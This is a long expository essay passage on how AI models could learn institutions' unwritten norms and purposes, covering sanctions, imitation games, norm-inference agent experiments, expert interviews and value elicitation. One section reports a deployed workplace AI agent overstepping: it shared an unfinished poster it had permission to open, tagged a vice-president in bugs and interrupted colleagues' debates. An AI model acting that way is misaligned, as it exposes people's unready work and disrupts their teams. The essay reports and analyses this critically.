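The model trained on teachers' judgements has the best chance of explaining what the mission statement means by good teaching. It might, for instance, distinguish the most popular lecturer, who gives students answers to memorise, from a less popular one who teaches them to find their own. However, past promotions have influenced which teachers remain, so some of the best may have left. Those who agreed to take part may also care more about teaching than their colleagues do. The model could learn from their judgements how to recognise good teaching,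 but not how much research the university should give up for it.

Copying conduct does the most harm when the model's advice influences the decisions from which later models learn. The committee chose the researcher in eight out of ten close cases. A model that always recommends the more likely winner will recommend the researcher in all ten. If the committee follows this advice, its new decisions will contain no exceptions, and a model trained on them will infer a stronger preference for research than the committee had. Under the noisy rationality formula, an 80% rate implies that promoting the researcher is worth about 1.4 units more than promoting the teacher. At 100%, no finite difference fits best, because a larger one always fits better.

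The two lost exceptions may have been the best evidence of the university's aims. Perhaps a committee member had sat in on a class and persuaded the others that the teaching was extraordinary. A model could keep the old proportions by recommending a teacher in a random fifth of cases, but it would usually pick the wrong cases unless it had learned what made the exceptions persuasive.

Lecturers who saw that teaching never won would spend less time on it or move elsewhere, so the committee would see fewer outstanding teachers. The record would seem to confirm that the university's strength was research, although the model had helped to bring this about.

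Argyris and Schön's account of learning explains why greater accuracy would not help. In single-loop learning, people correct errors while keeping their aims, as a thermostat corrects the temperature without changing its setting. In double-loop learning, they also reconsider their aims and norms. A model trained on promotions could help the committee apply its present standard more consistently, and might even remove some favouritism, but nothing in its training data would indicate that the standard was wrong.

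Showing the committee where the three models' answers disagree would be more useful than averaging them, since an average would be a compromise that nobody at the university had chosen. The committee could then say whether it had failed to recognise a good teacher, had made a justified exception, or really did want research to come first. Its answer would be another professed norm, so the next few promotions would have to show whether the members meant it.

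## Learning unwritten norms by taking part

A new member of that promotion committee could test whether her colleagues meant what they said by arguing for the teacher and watching how they reacted, without waiting for the next few promotions. If they changed the subject, she would have learned something that was in neither the mission statement nor the promotion record.

Newcomers learn much of what an institution expects from sanctions, as Breed's reporters did. A sanction is a response that penalises a breach of a norm. It may be only a silence or a missing invitation, and the people who impose it seldom state the norm. Sanctions are useful evidence because they distinguish what a group requires from what its members merely happen to do.

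Suppose a new nurse notices that at every handover her colleagues stand up, hold a blue folder, give the patient's age and mention who is at home. If everyone always does all four, watching more handovers will not show her which of them the ward requires. If it requires only one, she can identify it in two handovers. At the first, she leaves out two of the habits, and whether anyone objects tells her which pair contains the required one. At the second, she leaves out one of that pair.

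Real colleagues are less reliable, because they may let a beginner off or stay silent for some other reason. Suppose they overlook half of a newcomer's breaches, and the nurse starts out thinking there is an even chance that a habit is required. If she drops it three times and nobody reacts, there is still a one in nine chance that it is required. A sanction can also show that a habit is required without showing why. A nurse who learns that she must mention who is at home may not know whether this protects the patient or completes a form.

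### Doing the work and talking about it

Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger, who studied apprenticeship, argued that people learn a practice by taking part in it, starting with simple, low-risk tasks that still contribute to the work and gradually taking on more central ones. Along the way, newcomers pick up the vocabulary and the principles members use to organise their work. Lave and Wenger called this process legitimate peripheral participation. Established members make it legitimate by accepting the newcomer, and they also control what the newcomer may see and do. On this view, someone who has only memorised statements about a practice has not yet learned it. The same would apply to a language model that has read only a hospital's manuals.

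In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue instead that an individual can acquire a community's understanding of the world through talk alone, though they agree that the community needs both practice and talk to develop it. They call what the individual acquires interactional expertise. Collins once illustrated the idea with a lion cub that could learn to talk. If it grew up among people, the cub could learn to recognise and discuss chairs as we do, although its legs are the wrong shape for sitting on them.

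Their boldest claim is that such a person could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They test it with imitation games, in which a judge questions a member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell which is which. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, and judges could not distinguish them from people with normal colour vision, according to *Scientists Know Better Than You*, a Scientific American interview with Collins.

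Collins, a sociologist, also tried to pass as one of the gravitational wave physicists he had studied for years. A physicist asked Collins and a real specialist seven technical questions, and nine other specialists read the answers. Seven could not tell which answers were from the specialist, and two thought Collins was the physicist. In a later test with eight questions, Collins scored about as well as the specialists and much better than other physicists and sociologists.

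These tests left a good deal out. In the first, the organisers banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans acknowledge that their boldest claim is hard to prove, because they would have to show that a successful pretender learned only from talk. They also think the claim needs modifying for some conditions that affect the brain's early development.

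If they are right, a language model's lack of a body need not prevent it from understanding nursing. But they regard language as a practice full of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through long immersion rather than from manuals and may lose without regular contact with practitioners.

They illustrate this with an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO gravitational wave project. Barish said a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level the 4-kilometre detectors would need. Collins asked whether the prototype had used the same configuration as the detectors would. It had not, and Barish agreed that a new configuration could add its own noise, although he considered this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one. In notes on the transcript, Collins challenged readers to guess his question before reading it. Readers who failed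 to guess it had less expertise than a clear explanation had made them feel they had. A fluent summary of a hospital's aims could give a model's users similar false confidence.

Language models can now pass some imitation games. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and one another in Finnish. The researchers expected the model to fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. In the final verdicts, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the model for the human and 3 were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

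The sample was too small to show that people cannot tell the difference. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a 95% interval for the judges' average score is about −0.30 to 0.36. Ordinary Finnish life is also much better documented than work on a particular ward. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier game among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

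### A hidden rule and a silent community

Imitation games test what a model has already absorbed, but a newcomer often has to learn norms that aren't in any training text. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reading the Room* by inventing norms. Two copies of GPT-5 nano formed a community that discussed difficult multiple-choice questions, and a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, tried to join in. The community enforced one of 48 norms, such as including a star emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If Gemma's message followed the norm, the community shared its answers and reasoning, which helped Gemma answer correctly. Otherwise, Gemma received only "No response."

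The newcomer first observed the community, then took part more and more over the course of 50 questions. Wynn and colleagues initially gave it only a memory of its last ten discussions. Its accuracy stalled below 30%, and it seldom followed the norms, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet.

They conclude that models need a separate component for inferring norms, but this comparison does not establish that. The newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm and told it only to find constructive ways to restart the dialogue if other agents would not engage. A person in this position might also try a friendlier tone or a better argument before suspecting a hidden rule about emojis. Adding a sentence to the instructions saying that a hidden rule existed would have shown how much of the failure came from not knowing to look for one.

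The researchers then added a module that edited the newcomer's messages. They tried four designs, each with GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match sample conversations, without stating a rule |
| Infer + Edit | Describes the community's rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares the community's messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal, and looks for the simplest rule that separates them |
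| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member believes the rule is and how strongly they enforce it, then revises its own guess |

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit, the simplest, did best on average, with 61% of messages following the norm. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B but only 6% with Qwen3 8B.

These scores combine two abilities, detecting the norm and carrying it out. The modules succeeded 61% of the time on norms that required one small insertion, but only 17% of the time on norms that required an exact count. When the norm was to replace "and" with "drendal", they succeeded 15% of the time. A model could detect this rule and still break it by missing a single "and". Other differences have no obvious explanation. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit followed a norm of opening with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but less than 2% of the time when the word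 was "zorbax". The paper also reports two different averages for the norm of including a check mark, 79% and 55%, so only the larger contrasts are worth relying on.

### Copying more than the rule

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual community members quirks that nobody enforced. The better a model followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks, and many models copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module identified this norm but also listed a star and the words "side" and "velmish" as required, with a made-up use for each. In another, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module concluded that every response must contain "velmish".

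These two designs copied somewhat less than the others, probably because they gave more weight to the community's sanctions. They could have improved further by comparing members, since everyone followed the norm but the quirks belonged to individuals. The newcomer could also have left out one behaviour at a time, as the nurse did, but no module could plan such a test. A random schedule decided when the newcomer took part, and the modules interpreted whatever happened. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should include a check on whether the community would still have penalised a message without a particular behaviour.

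Copying a harmless quirk is not necessarily a mistake. If including an extra star has no downside and refusing would mean losing the others' help, a cautious newcomer may as well include it. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms, but they copy fewer when copying has a downside.

The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words, told the models about the limit, and gave the community quirks that used up much of it, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model. For Gemma 4 31B, previously the best model, both fell by more than half with every module.

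Wynn and colleagues interpret this as indiscriminate imitation. The modules clearly failed to adapt to the cost, but their instructions may explain some of the copying. Direct Edit's prompt asked for a message consistent with the patterns in the sample conversations, so a model that copied a sonnet was following its instructions. The other prompts asked for a rule or criterion, so the failures of modules using them are more informative. Some of the costly quirks, such as reasoning in twelve numbered steps, also look like sensible advice for a difficult question.

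The experiment tested only three fairly small models, so it cannot show how larger ones would behave. Gemma 4 31B followed norms 69% of the time before the researchers added quirks, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Larger models would probably follow norms better. It is less clear whether they would also copy more selectively, because the two abilities did not improve together in this experiment.

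### Rules without a purpose

This study used arbitrary norms so that no model could know them in advance. It therefore tests whether models can detect a norm, but not whether they can grasp the purpose behind one. A model that learns to write "plok" learns nothing about what the community would want in an unfamiliar situation.

Real norms may be easier to detect because they have purposes. A nurse who knows that staff on a ward try to send patients home safely will guess that who is at home matters more than the colour of the folder. A model could make the same guess from its general knowledge of hospitals. But the guess could be wrong on this ward, where the blue folder might hold resuscitation instructions.

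Sanctions can also teach newcomers norms that work against an institution's purpose, such as paying doubtful claims at Kerr's insurance company. At Ravenswood, a nurse who went into the alley might have been reprimanded, while the sanction that penalized staying inside, Clinton's threat to the hospital's funding, came from outside the hospital. Even a model that had learned perfectly from the hospital's own reprimands would have inferred that staff should stay inside.

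A variation on the experiment could test whether newcomers infer a norm's purpose. The community could require each message to include whatever a reader would need to check it, instead of a fixed phrase. A factual claim would need a source, and a numerical answer would need its working. A newcomer that had learned only "always cite a source" would fail on the first numerical question, while one that had understood the purpose would show its working without being refused again.

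### An AI teammate's mistakes

In a real workplace, norms usually have purposes and colleagues react to breaches. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that a large technology company introduced to more than 20 teams over five months. The agent could read teams' chats and shared documents, file bug reports, schedule meetings and message people without waiting for a request. They interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, most of them software engineers.

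The agent often misunderstood how teams worked. It treated every shared file as current and quoted old or speculative notes as though they were settled. It mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions, and one team's developers arrived in the morning to find many comments about them. It turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened, and it tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

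The agent also shared information that people were not ready to share. One participant told colleagues that a poster was looking good and that they would see it soon. The agent promptly posted a link to the unfinished version. It had permission to open the folder, but that did not mean it should show the contents to anyone else.

In group chats, the agent took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the writer's language. It interrupted lively debates to suggest that the participants meet and resolve their differences. Someone then had to decline a meeting that neither they nor their colleague had wanted.

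A colleague would probably have understood the purposes behind these norms. People keep old drafts to see how a plan developed, and hold back a poster so that others don't see it until it's finished. The agent did better when the relevant evidence was easy to see. For example, it suggested turning a long exchange into a meeting, and asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel to move to a side thread.

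The participants' reactions suggest that an AI newcomer may get less help than a human one. One participant said that people take the time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful already. Another learned not to trust the agent and began ignoring it. Some teams moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to places where it could not read them. These responses are sanctions, but they also remove evidence the agent would need in order to improve. In Lave and Wenger's terms, established members were withdrawing the agent's access to the practice.

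Direct correction did not always help either. When one participant told the agent to stop responding so much, it agreed, but the participant could not see what had changed in its memory. When an engineering lead publicly told it to stop talking, the agent sent the lead a private message asking for such feedback offline. The lead was impressed enough to share a screenshot. Criticising people in private is a workplace norm, but the participants had not agreed on whether human etiquette applied to an agent.

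Some teams responded by giving the agent something like an apprenticeship. One treated it as a new hire and gave it low-stakes tasks in an internal chat where the team could correct its mistakes. A participant elsewhere also wanted the agent to start this way and complained, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space".

Qadri and colleagues used the agent to provoke reactions, not to measure its performance, so these interviews do not show how often it made mistakes. The researchers also did not test whether it learned from five months of taking part. Its developers had designed it to be highly proactive, and an agent with the same understanding that spoke less might have caused much less trouble. Some of the paper's authors developed the agent, although the interviewers had no part in its design.

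### Tact in workplace email

An agent that writes to colleagues also has to judge what to leave unsaid. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu et al., 2026) begins with Robert Jackall's 1988 study of corporate managers, who learned that reporting a serious problem to their boss could make the boss look negligent for missing it. Instead, they spread the news informally among their peers until the right people knew, without anyone being on record as having reported it.

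Nguyen and colleagues created a game in which players write emails as a human resources officer. In one scenario, they have to refuse a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o played the recipients and decided whether each email had succeeded. People's emails passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. The models wrote longer emails, which explained only part of their advantage. Some players also made little effort. One told the engineer, "don't worry about it bro, thats a you problem." The human score is therefore a poor guide to how well experienced staff would do.

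The researchers then had a range of models compare the emails. Stronger models tended to prefer tactful emails, while weaker ones preferred direct ones. The two groups disagreed, for instance, about reminding the engineer that his new salary was higher than his old one. Weaker models counted this in an email's favour, but a stronger one called it condescending, and the researchers also thought it tactless. Under their scoring guide for this scenario, any email that mentions salary gets the lowest mark for tact. The stronger models' apparent preference for tact therefore partly reflects their dislike of emails that mention salary. In two of the five scenarios, tact explained the models' disagreements less well.

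The study does not show whether models' judgements match people's, because no panel of people judged which emails were better. Two people rated the tone of four emails, as a check on a model's ratings of empathy and formality. The most capable models agreed with each other moderately (about 0.5, where 1 is perfect), but they could all be making the same mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models' common standards may differ from people's. If models come to read and filter more workplace email, people may start writing to suit them, and the models would then help create the norms they appeared to have learned.

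A direct test would be to ask experienced managers at one company to rank the emails without knowing who wrote them, and compare their rankings with the models'. Close agreement would show that the models had learned what those managers consider tactful, but not that this tact served the company. In a firm like those Jackall described, managers might prefer an email that concealed who knew about a problem, even though the company needed to hear about it.

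## Eliciting purposes from practitioners

Practitioners know things about their work that no document or decision record contains. The simplest way to learn the purpose of a manager's tact is to ask the manager, but practitioners often answer a direct question with only the official goal or a theory they invent on the spot. Even willing, articulate experts leave out much of what they know, and studies of surgeons have measured how much.

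In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt into the femoral artery. Surgeons who recalled the procedure without help left out almost 70% of the information a novice would need.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar test, in which researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens an airway through the neck. The researchers compared the lessons with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 10 of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, only 13% of the time. In later interviews, they described 20 of the 46 steps unprompted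 and 31 after prompting.

The usual explanation is that years of practice make knowledge automatic, so experts lose conscious access to it. They omit it unintentionally, and would probably be surprised to see what they left out. Of the things they omit, decisions matter most for inferring purposes, because people are most likely to reveal their aims when they choose between two courses of action.

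These figures come from very few people, and the list came partly from interviews with other surgeons. A step that every surgeon forgets would be missing from the list too, so the experts may have omitted more than the study found. On the other hand, some of the listed steps may be one surgeon's habit, which a colleague could reasonably leave out. Nobody asked these surgeons what the procedure was for, since the answer is obvious. But if people forget to mention decisions they make themselves, they will probably also forget to mention the aims behind those decisions.

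### From a rule to its purpose

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide as they work. The methods include watching experts, having them think aloud, and questioning them about past incidents, as *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* explains.

*Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* describes how researchers studied an operation on the spine. They first read handbooks and case reports and watched videos. They then broke the operation into tasks and worked out what kind of knowledge each task required. They observed real operations and interviewed experts only after this preparation. Finally, they checked the results for agreement and put them into a form that other people could use. The preparation keeps interviewers from asking experts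 about what the handbooks already contain. A language model that has read a hospital's policies could do much of it.

The interviews need specific prompts. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends going through an operation step by step and asking the expert for missing information, examples of good and bad performance, and errors they have made or seen. This typically takes more than 15 experts and three to six months. Most studies of this kind are small, but in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies. They found it hard to keep the interviewing consistent across a large team.

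The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. The interview covers one difficult incident. The expert first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer and the expert then go back over it to establish the order of events and mark each point where the expert could have acted differently. Next, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each of these points, what they were trying to achieve and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks what would have been different if, for example, the stairs had been concrete or a beginner had been in charge.

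"What were you trying to achieve at that moment?" is much easier to answer than "What is this hospital for?" But people remember an incident in the light of how it ended. Anyone interviewed about the afternoon at Ravenswood would have known that the boy died. For *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety*, researchers instead wrote scenarios of complex but ordinary situations in anaesthesia, based on earlier observations, and asked experts to reflect on them. With scenarios, every expert considers the same case, and the interviewer can include cases that have never happened.

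The most useful scenarios for finding a rule's purpose are pairs in which following the rule and serving its purpose require different decisions. In an invented example, an interviewer asks a ward sister what a rule against discharging patients after eight in the evening is for. She says, "Safety, I suppose. It's always been the policy." The interviewer then asks when the rule last seemed wrong to her. She remembers a woman whose daughter arrived at half past eight to drive her home, and says, "I let her go. The daughter was staying all week."

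The interviewer then reverses the case. It is two in the afternoon, so the rule allows a discharge, but the patient can barely stand and lives alone. "He stays until somebody's been round to the house," she says. The interviewer asks what she would do if he could walk, understood the risk and wanted to leave. "Then he goes, and I ring him in the morning." Finally, the interviewer asks what she would do if the man who can barely stand were in the last bed and someone with chest pain needed it. She takes longer to answer. "I'd put him in a chair in the day room and get hold of his neighbour. I wouldn't send him home to nobody."

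Next, the interviewer suggests an explanation that is probably wrong: the rule exists to save the night staff paperwork. "It does help," she says, "but I'd do the paperwork if there was family waiting." The interviewer waits until now to propose that the rule's purpose is to keep patients who can't manage alone from going home to an empty house, even when the ward needs the bed. She corrects this to include patients who "would be frightened."

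The rule concerned the time of day, but the sister's purpose is about who will be there when the patient gets home. Her answer is specific enough for a colleague to disagree with, and it includes something the ward would give up. It might still be her view alone, or an ideal she seldom lives up to. The interviewer should put the same cases to other staff separately, then check whether the ward keeps frail patients who live alone when they become fit to leave in the afternoon.

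### Answers that the interview creates

People readily explain their choices even when they don't know what caused them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them. Similarly, a ward sister who let the woman go because the ward was busy might sincerely remember that she had thought about the daughter.

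Asking about particular cases makes this less likely but does not prevent it. As a check, the interviewer can present two cases, well apart in the interview, that differ only in something the practitioner has called irrelevant. If she gives different answers, her stated reason is incomplete.

Interviewers find it harder to notice when their own questions are leading. "You're worried about people being on their own, aren't you?" would have suggested a purpose to the sister, and she might have agreed because it reflects well on her. The choice of cases can be just as leading. Most of the interviewer's cases varied who was at home, so they were unlikely to reveal that the rule also stops patients leaving without medicines after the pharmacy has closed. It therefore helps to ask for the practitioner's own example first, and to offer at least one wrong summary, because someone who agrees with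 it as warmly as with the right one is being polite.

Rank can also distort what people tell an interviewer. If a consultant explains the rule in a meeting, the nurses may repeat the explanation or say nothing, and the interviewer will record a consensus. Interviewing people separately, beginning with the most junior, avoids some of this. The final account should also include disagreements, since a summary that both a consultant and a porter could accept may be no more informative than the mission statement.

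### A guide to tutoring drawn from what tutors did

A model could read what experts did and draft an explanation for them, so they wouldn't have to explain themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches in maths tutoring. They preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand.

They used another team's collection of 700 conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of American primary school. Each ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. That team had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and condensed their answers into three steps: inferring the type of error, choosing a strategy, and identifying the intention behind the strategy.

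Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It wrote an eight-step guide, and one step was to acknowledge the child's effort before correcting anything. The researchers then recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave five groups of them different guidance. Each person replied to five children's mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far each group's average score fell below the score for the experts' replies to the same mistakes.

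| Guidance | Novices | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 94 | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three steps | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, in any format | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices given the last guide scored 0.52 points higher than novices given the experts' own steps, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). They may not have matched the experts, since the 95% interval for the gap between the two groups runs from −0.78 to 0.61.

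The advantage over the experts' steps was mainly in caring, at 0.82 points. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant, and the published figures imply it was only about 0.2 points. About 60% of replies from novices with the last guide began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the experts' framework, encouragement was one of about ten strategies, so a beginner could easily skip it. Perhaps the experts encouraged children without thinking to mention it, as Polanyi would expect. But the last guide may also have done better because an instruction to start with praise is very easy to follow.

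The format of the guide may matter as much as its source. GPT-4o's three-step guide came from the same conversations as its eight-step guide, yet it helped novices no more than the experts' framework did. That framework also describes how experts classify their options, and it reads less like instructions for beginners. A fairer comparison would have the experts write such instructions, or have GPT-4o turn their framework into a list of concrete actions. If novices then did as well as they did with the eight-step guide, the experts would have had more trouble presenting their knowledge than putting it into words.

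In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Replies based on its guide from the conversations scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' framework, but overall they were not significantly better than replies based on general teaching tips from two university websites. They were more useful, by 0.40 and 0.60 points, while replies based on the general tips scored well on caring. The ranking of the guides could therefore depend on how much weight is given to usefulness and to caring.

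GPT-4o was scoring work written with its own guidance. However, another company's model gave similar results, and when eight experienced tutors rated a sample of 40 replies, their ranking correlated fairly well with GPT-4o's (0.71 overall, but 0.54 for usefulness). The comparison with the unguided group is less reliable because the researchers excluded people who could not identify the steps in their guidance, a check that could not apply to people who had none. This would have removed careless participants mainly from the guided groups.

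GPT-4o is now an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave similar results in the test without novices, but the experts' framework did better with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. Current models would probably write better guides than any of these.

The study concerns tutoring skill, and the researchers had already decided what tutoring was for. They defined a useful reply as one that leads children to correct themselves instead of giving them the answer. A company that wanted children to finish as many exercises as possible might have preferred replies that gave the answer. The model produced a valuable description of how experts pursue an aim that someone else had chosen, but it did not have to infer the aim.

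### Models as interviewers

A model can also conduct the interviews, talking to far more people than a research team can, and at any hour. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues tested this in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), using 864 simulations of companies whose employees were also language models. The interviewer had to reconstruct the meaning of an undocumented data table. At first one specialist understood the whole table, and then pieces of that knowledge spread through the company by informal contact, much as a disease spreads.

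The interviewer usually began with junior employees. If someone mentioned a better-informed colleague, it interviewed that colleague next. After each exchange, it revised its description of the table, scored the description out of 10, and listed the gaps to ask about. It learned everything about the table 94.9% of the time, and could do so without speaking to the specialist.

The procedure would suit a real hospital, where the person who knows why a rule exists may not be in charge of it. But the task was much easier than finding a purpose, because an employee can state what a column in a table means and someone else can check the answer. The simulated employees also had no reason to be embarrassed. The interviewer relied on its own score to decide when it had enough information, so it might give a high score to a hospital's official goal if five managers each stated it fluently.

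Models have also interviewed real employees. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported on interviews that its model Claude had held with 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. Of these, 65% described AI mainly as helping them with tasks, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic had found a nearly even split when it analyzed actual conversations with Claude. The interviewees were not necessarily wrong about themselves, because the two samples contained different people and some users may rework a model's output after the conversation ends. Still, the comparison shows why an interviewer also needs the decision record, even for a subject much less sensitive than an institution's purpose.

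In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a model to interview 500 Americans about what a chatbot should do in contentious situations, such as when a Christian girl asks for advice about an abortion. The model asked what lay behind each person's first opinion and wrote the answer up as a value card, which lists what someone with that value pays attention to when choosing. For the abortion question, the card might list whether the girl has people she trusts, which is easier to recognise in practice than "compassion".

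Participants then saw pairs of cards, with a story about someone who had moved from one value to the other, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Each judgement becomes an arrow between two cards, and together the arrows form the moral graph. The cards with the most arrows pointing to them count as the wisest for that situation. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the graph was fair even if their own value did not come top.

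A hospital could use the same method to compare "notice whether the patient has someone to call" with "notice how many people are waiting for a bed", without simply counting votes or deferring to the consultants. But the model writes both the cards and the stories. If it describes a nurse's vague remark as a wise and generous value, she is likely to accept the description even though the model supplied it. The graph also records what people endorse on reflection, so it would be better evidence of what the hospital's purpose should be than of what it is.

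### Criteria and reasons

Experts can write down standards for a model without being interviewed. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, uses criteria that 262 physicians wrote for judging a model's replies in 5,000 conversations about health. Each of the 48,562 criteria applies to one conversation and adds or subtracts points. One criterion might add points for telling a patient to call an ambulance, and another might subtract points for burying that advice under a list of possible diagnoses.

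Physicians can more easily say what one reply should contain than define good medicine, and the points show how much each requirement matters relative to the others. A model could look for an aim that explains why a criterion appears in one case and not in a similar one. However, physicians can only write criteria they think of, and if they omit as much as the surgeons did, the most automatic parts of their judgement will be missing. Their criteria also describe good care anywhere, so learning about one hospital would require its own staff to write criteria for cases in which its rules and purposes conflict.

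Reasons can be more informative than choices because, as with the hospital's discharges, one choice can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologises for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asks for English. The other, much longer, politely asks what the two words mean. The person judging them preferred the longer reply and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Given only the choice, a model might instead infer that people like detail.

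Bell and colleagues had a model turn thousands of such reasons into general principles. They grouped similar principles, summarised each group, and kept the summaries that best predicted people's choices. They added principles from a survey in which people described how AI should behave in general. The final list had ten principles, five from each source. For comparison, they made another list from the choices alone.

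Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and values. This is weak evidence that the reasons helped, though, because that list also contained the general values. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured that list, and these themes were far more common in the survey than in people's reasons for their choices. Fairness, for instance, came up in 11.5% of the survey answers but only 0.7% of the reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set, and rated the principles learned from choices alone as slightly fairer.

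A third list, with the reasons but without the general values, would have isolated what the reasons contributed. It would also help to show the results to the people who gave the reasons, since they could judge whether a principle expresses what they meant, while strangers can only say whether they like it. Even then, the stated reasons would be as open to rationalisation as those of the shoppers with the stockings. Bell and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring the principles to predict choices, which is a good model for institutions. A ward sister's stated purpose deserves more confidence if it predicts discharges she has not discussed.

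### What AI made mathematicians say

Sometimes events present a whole profession with the contrasting cases. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) distinguishes the goals that mathematicians announce to students and funders from the implicit ones they actually pursue. He argues that mathematicians seldom had to separate these goals because progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Solving a hard problem tended to produce new techniques, people who wanted to learn them and eventually textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for their other goals, but AI makes it possible to solve problems without achieving those goals.

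Tao tries to state the goal of problem solving and revises his statement whenever he finds a case that fits the wording but not the purpose.

| Version of the goal | What it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | A flood of incorrect proofs |
| Also verify the solutions | Correct proofs that nobody understands |
| Also explain them clearly | Polished proofs that the community never absorbs |
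| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | Results that never reach the textbooks |
| Also build them into the definitive theory of the field | Left open, with a question mark |

Tao uses the method of the ward interview here, except that he answers his own questions. He identifies an aim that few people would list for a proof, which is to show readers where the difficulty lies. Tao thinks a proof can be too well written, because the awkward passages in a human author's work serve this aim. Polishing them away makes the proof easier to read but harder to learn from.

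A few weeks later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal stated the purpose much more briefly. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, calls problem solving "only a tool and proxy for achieving the primary goal of conceptual understanding". AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week earlier, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The signatories object to AI companies treating famous problems as a benchmark. They fear that a mass of true-or-false answers, announced in a rush, will crowd out the slow work of explaining ideas and passing them on to students.

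Mathematicians had expressed this purpose before the disruption, which mainly drew out how they rank it against solving problems. In 1994 William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote that mathematicians succeed when they help people to think more clearly about mathematics. An essay in Boston Review mentions that the word "understand" appeared in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from the author's department in one year. A model could have learned from such texts that mathematicians value understanding. The texts would have been less useful for learning whether they value it more than solving problems, because mathematicians had rarely had to choose between the two.

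Not all mathematicians accept the ranking. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who value understanding as a means of solving problems and those who value problems as a means of understanding. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, thinks it has been good to have both kinds, and does not want to tell many colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. A model that took the declaration as a statement of the purpose of mathematics would misdescribe these mathematicians.

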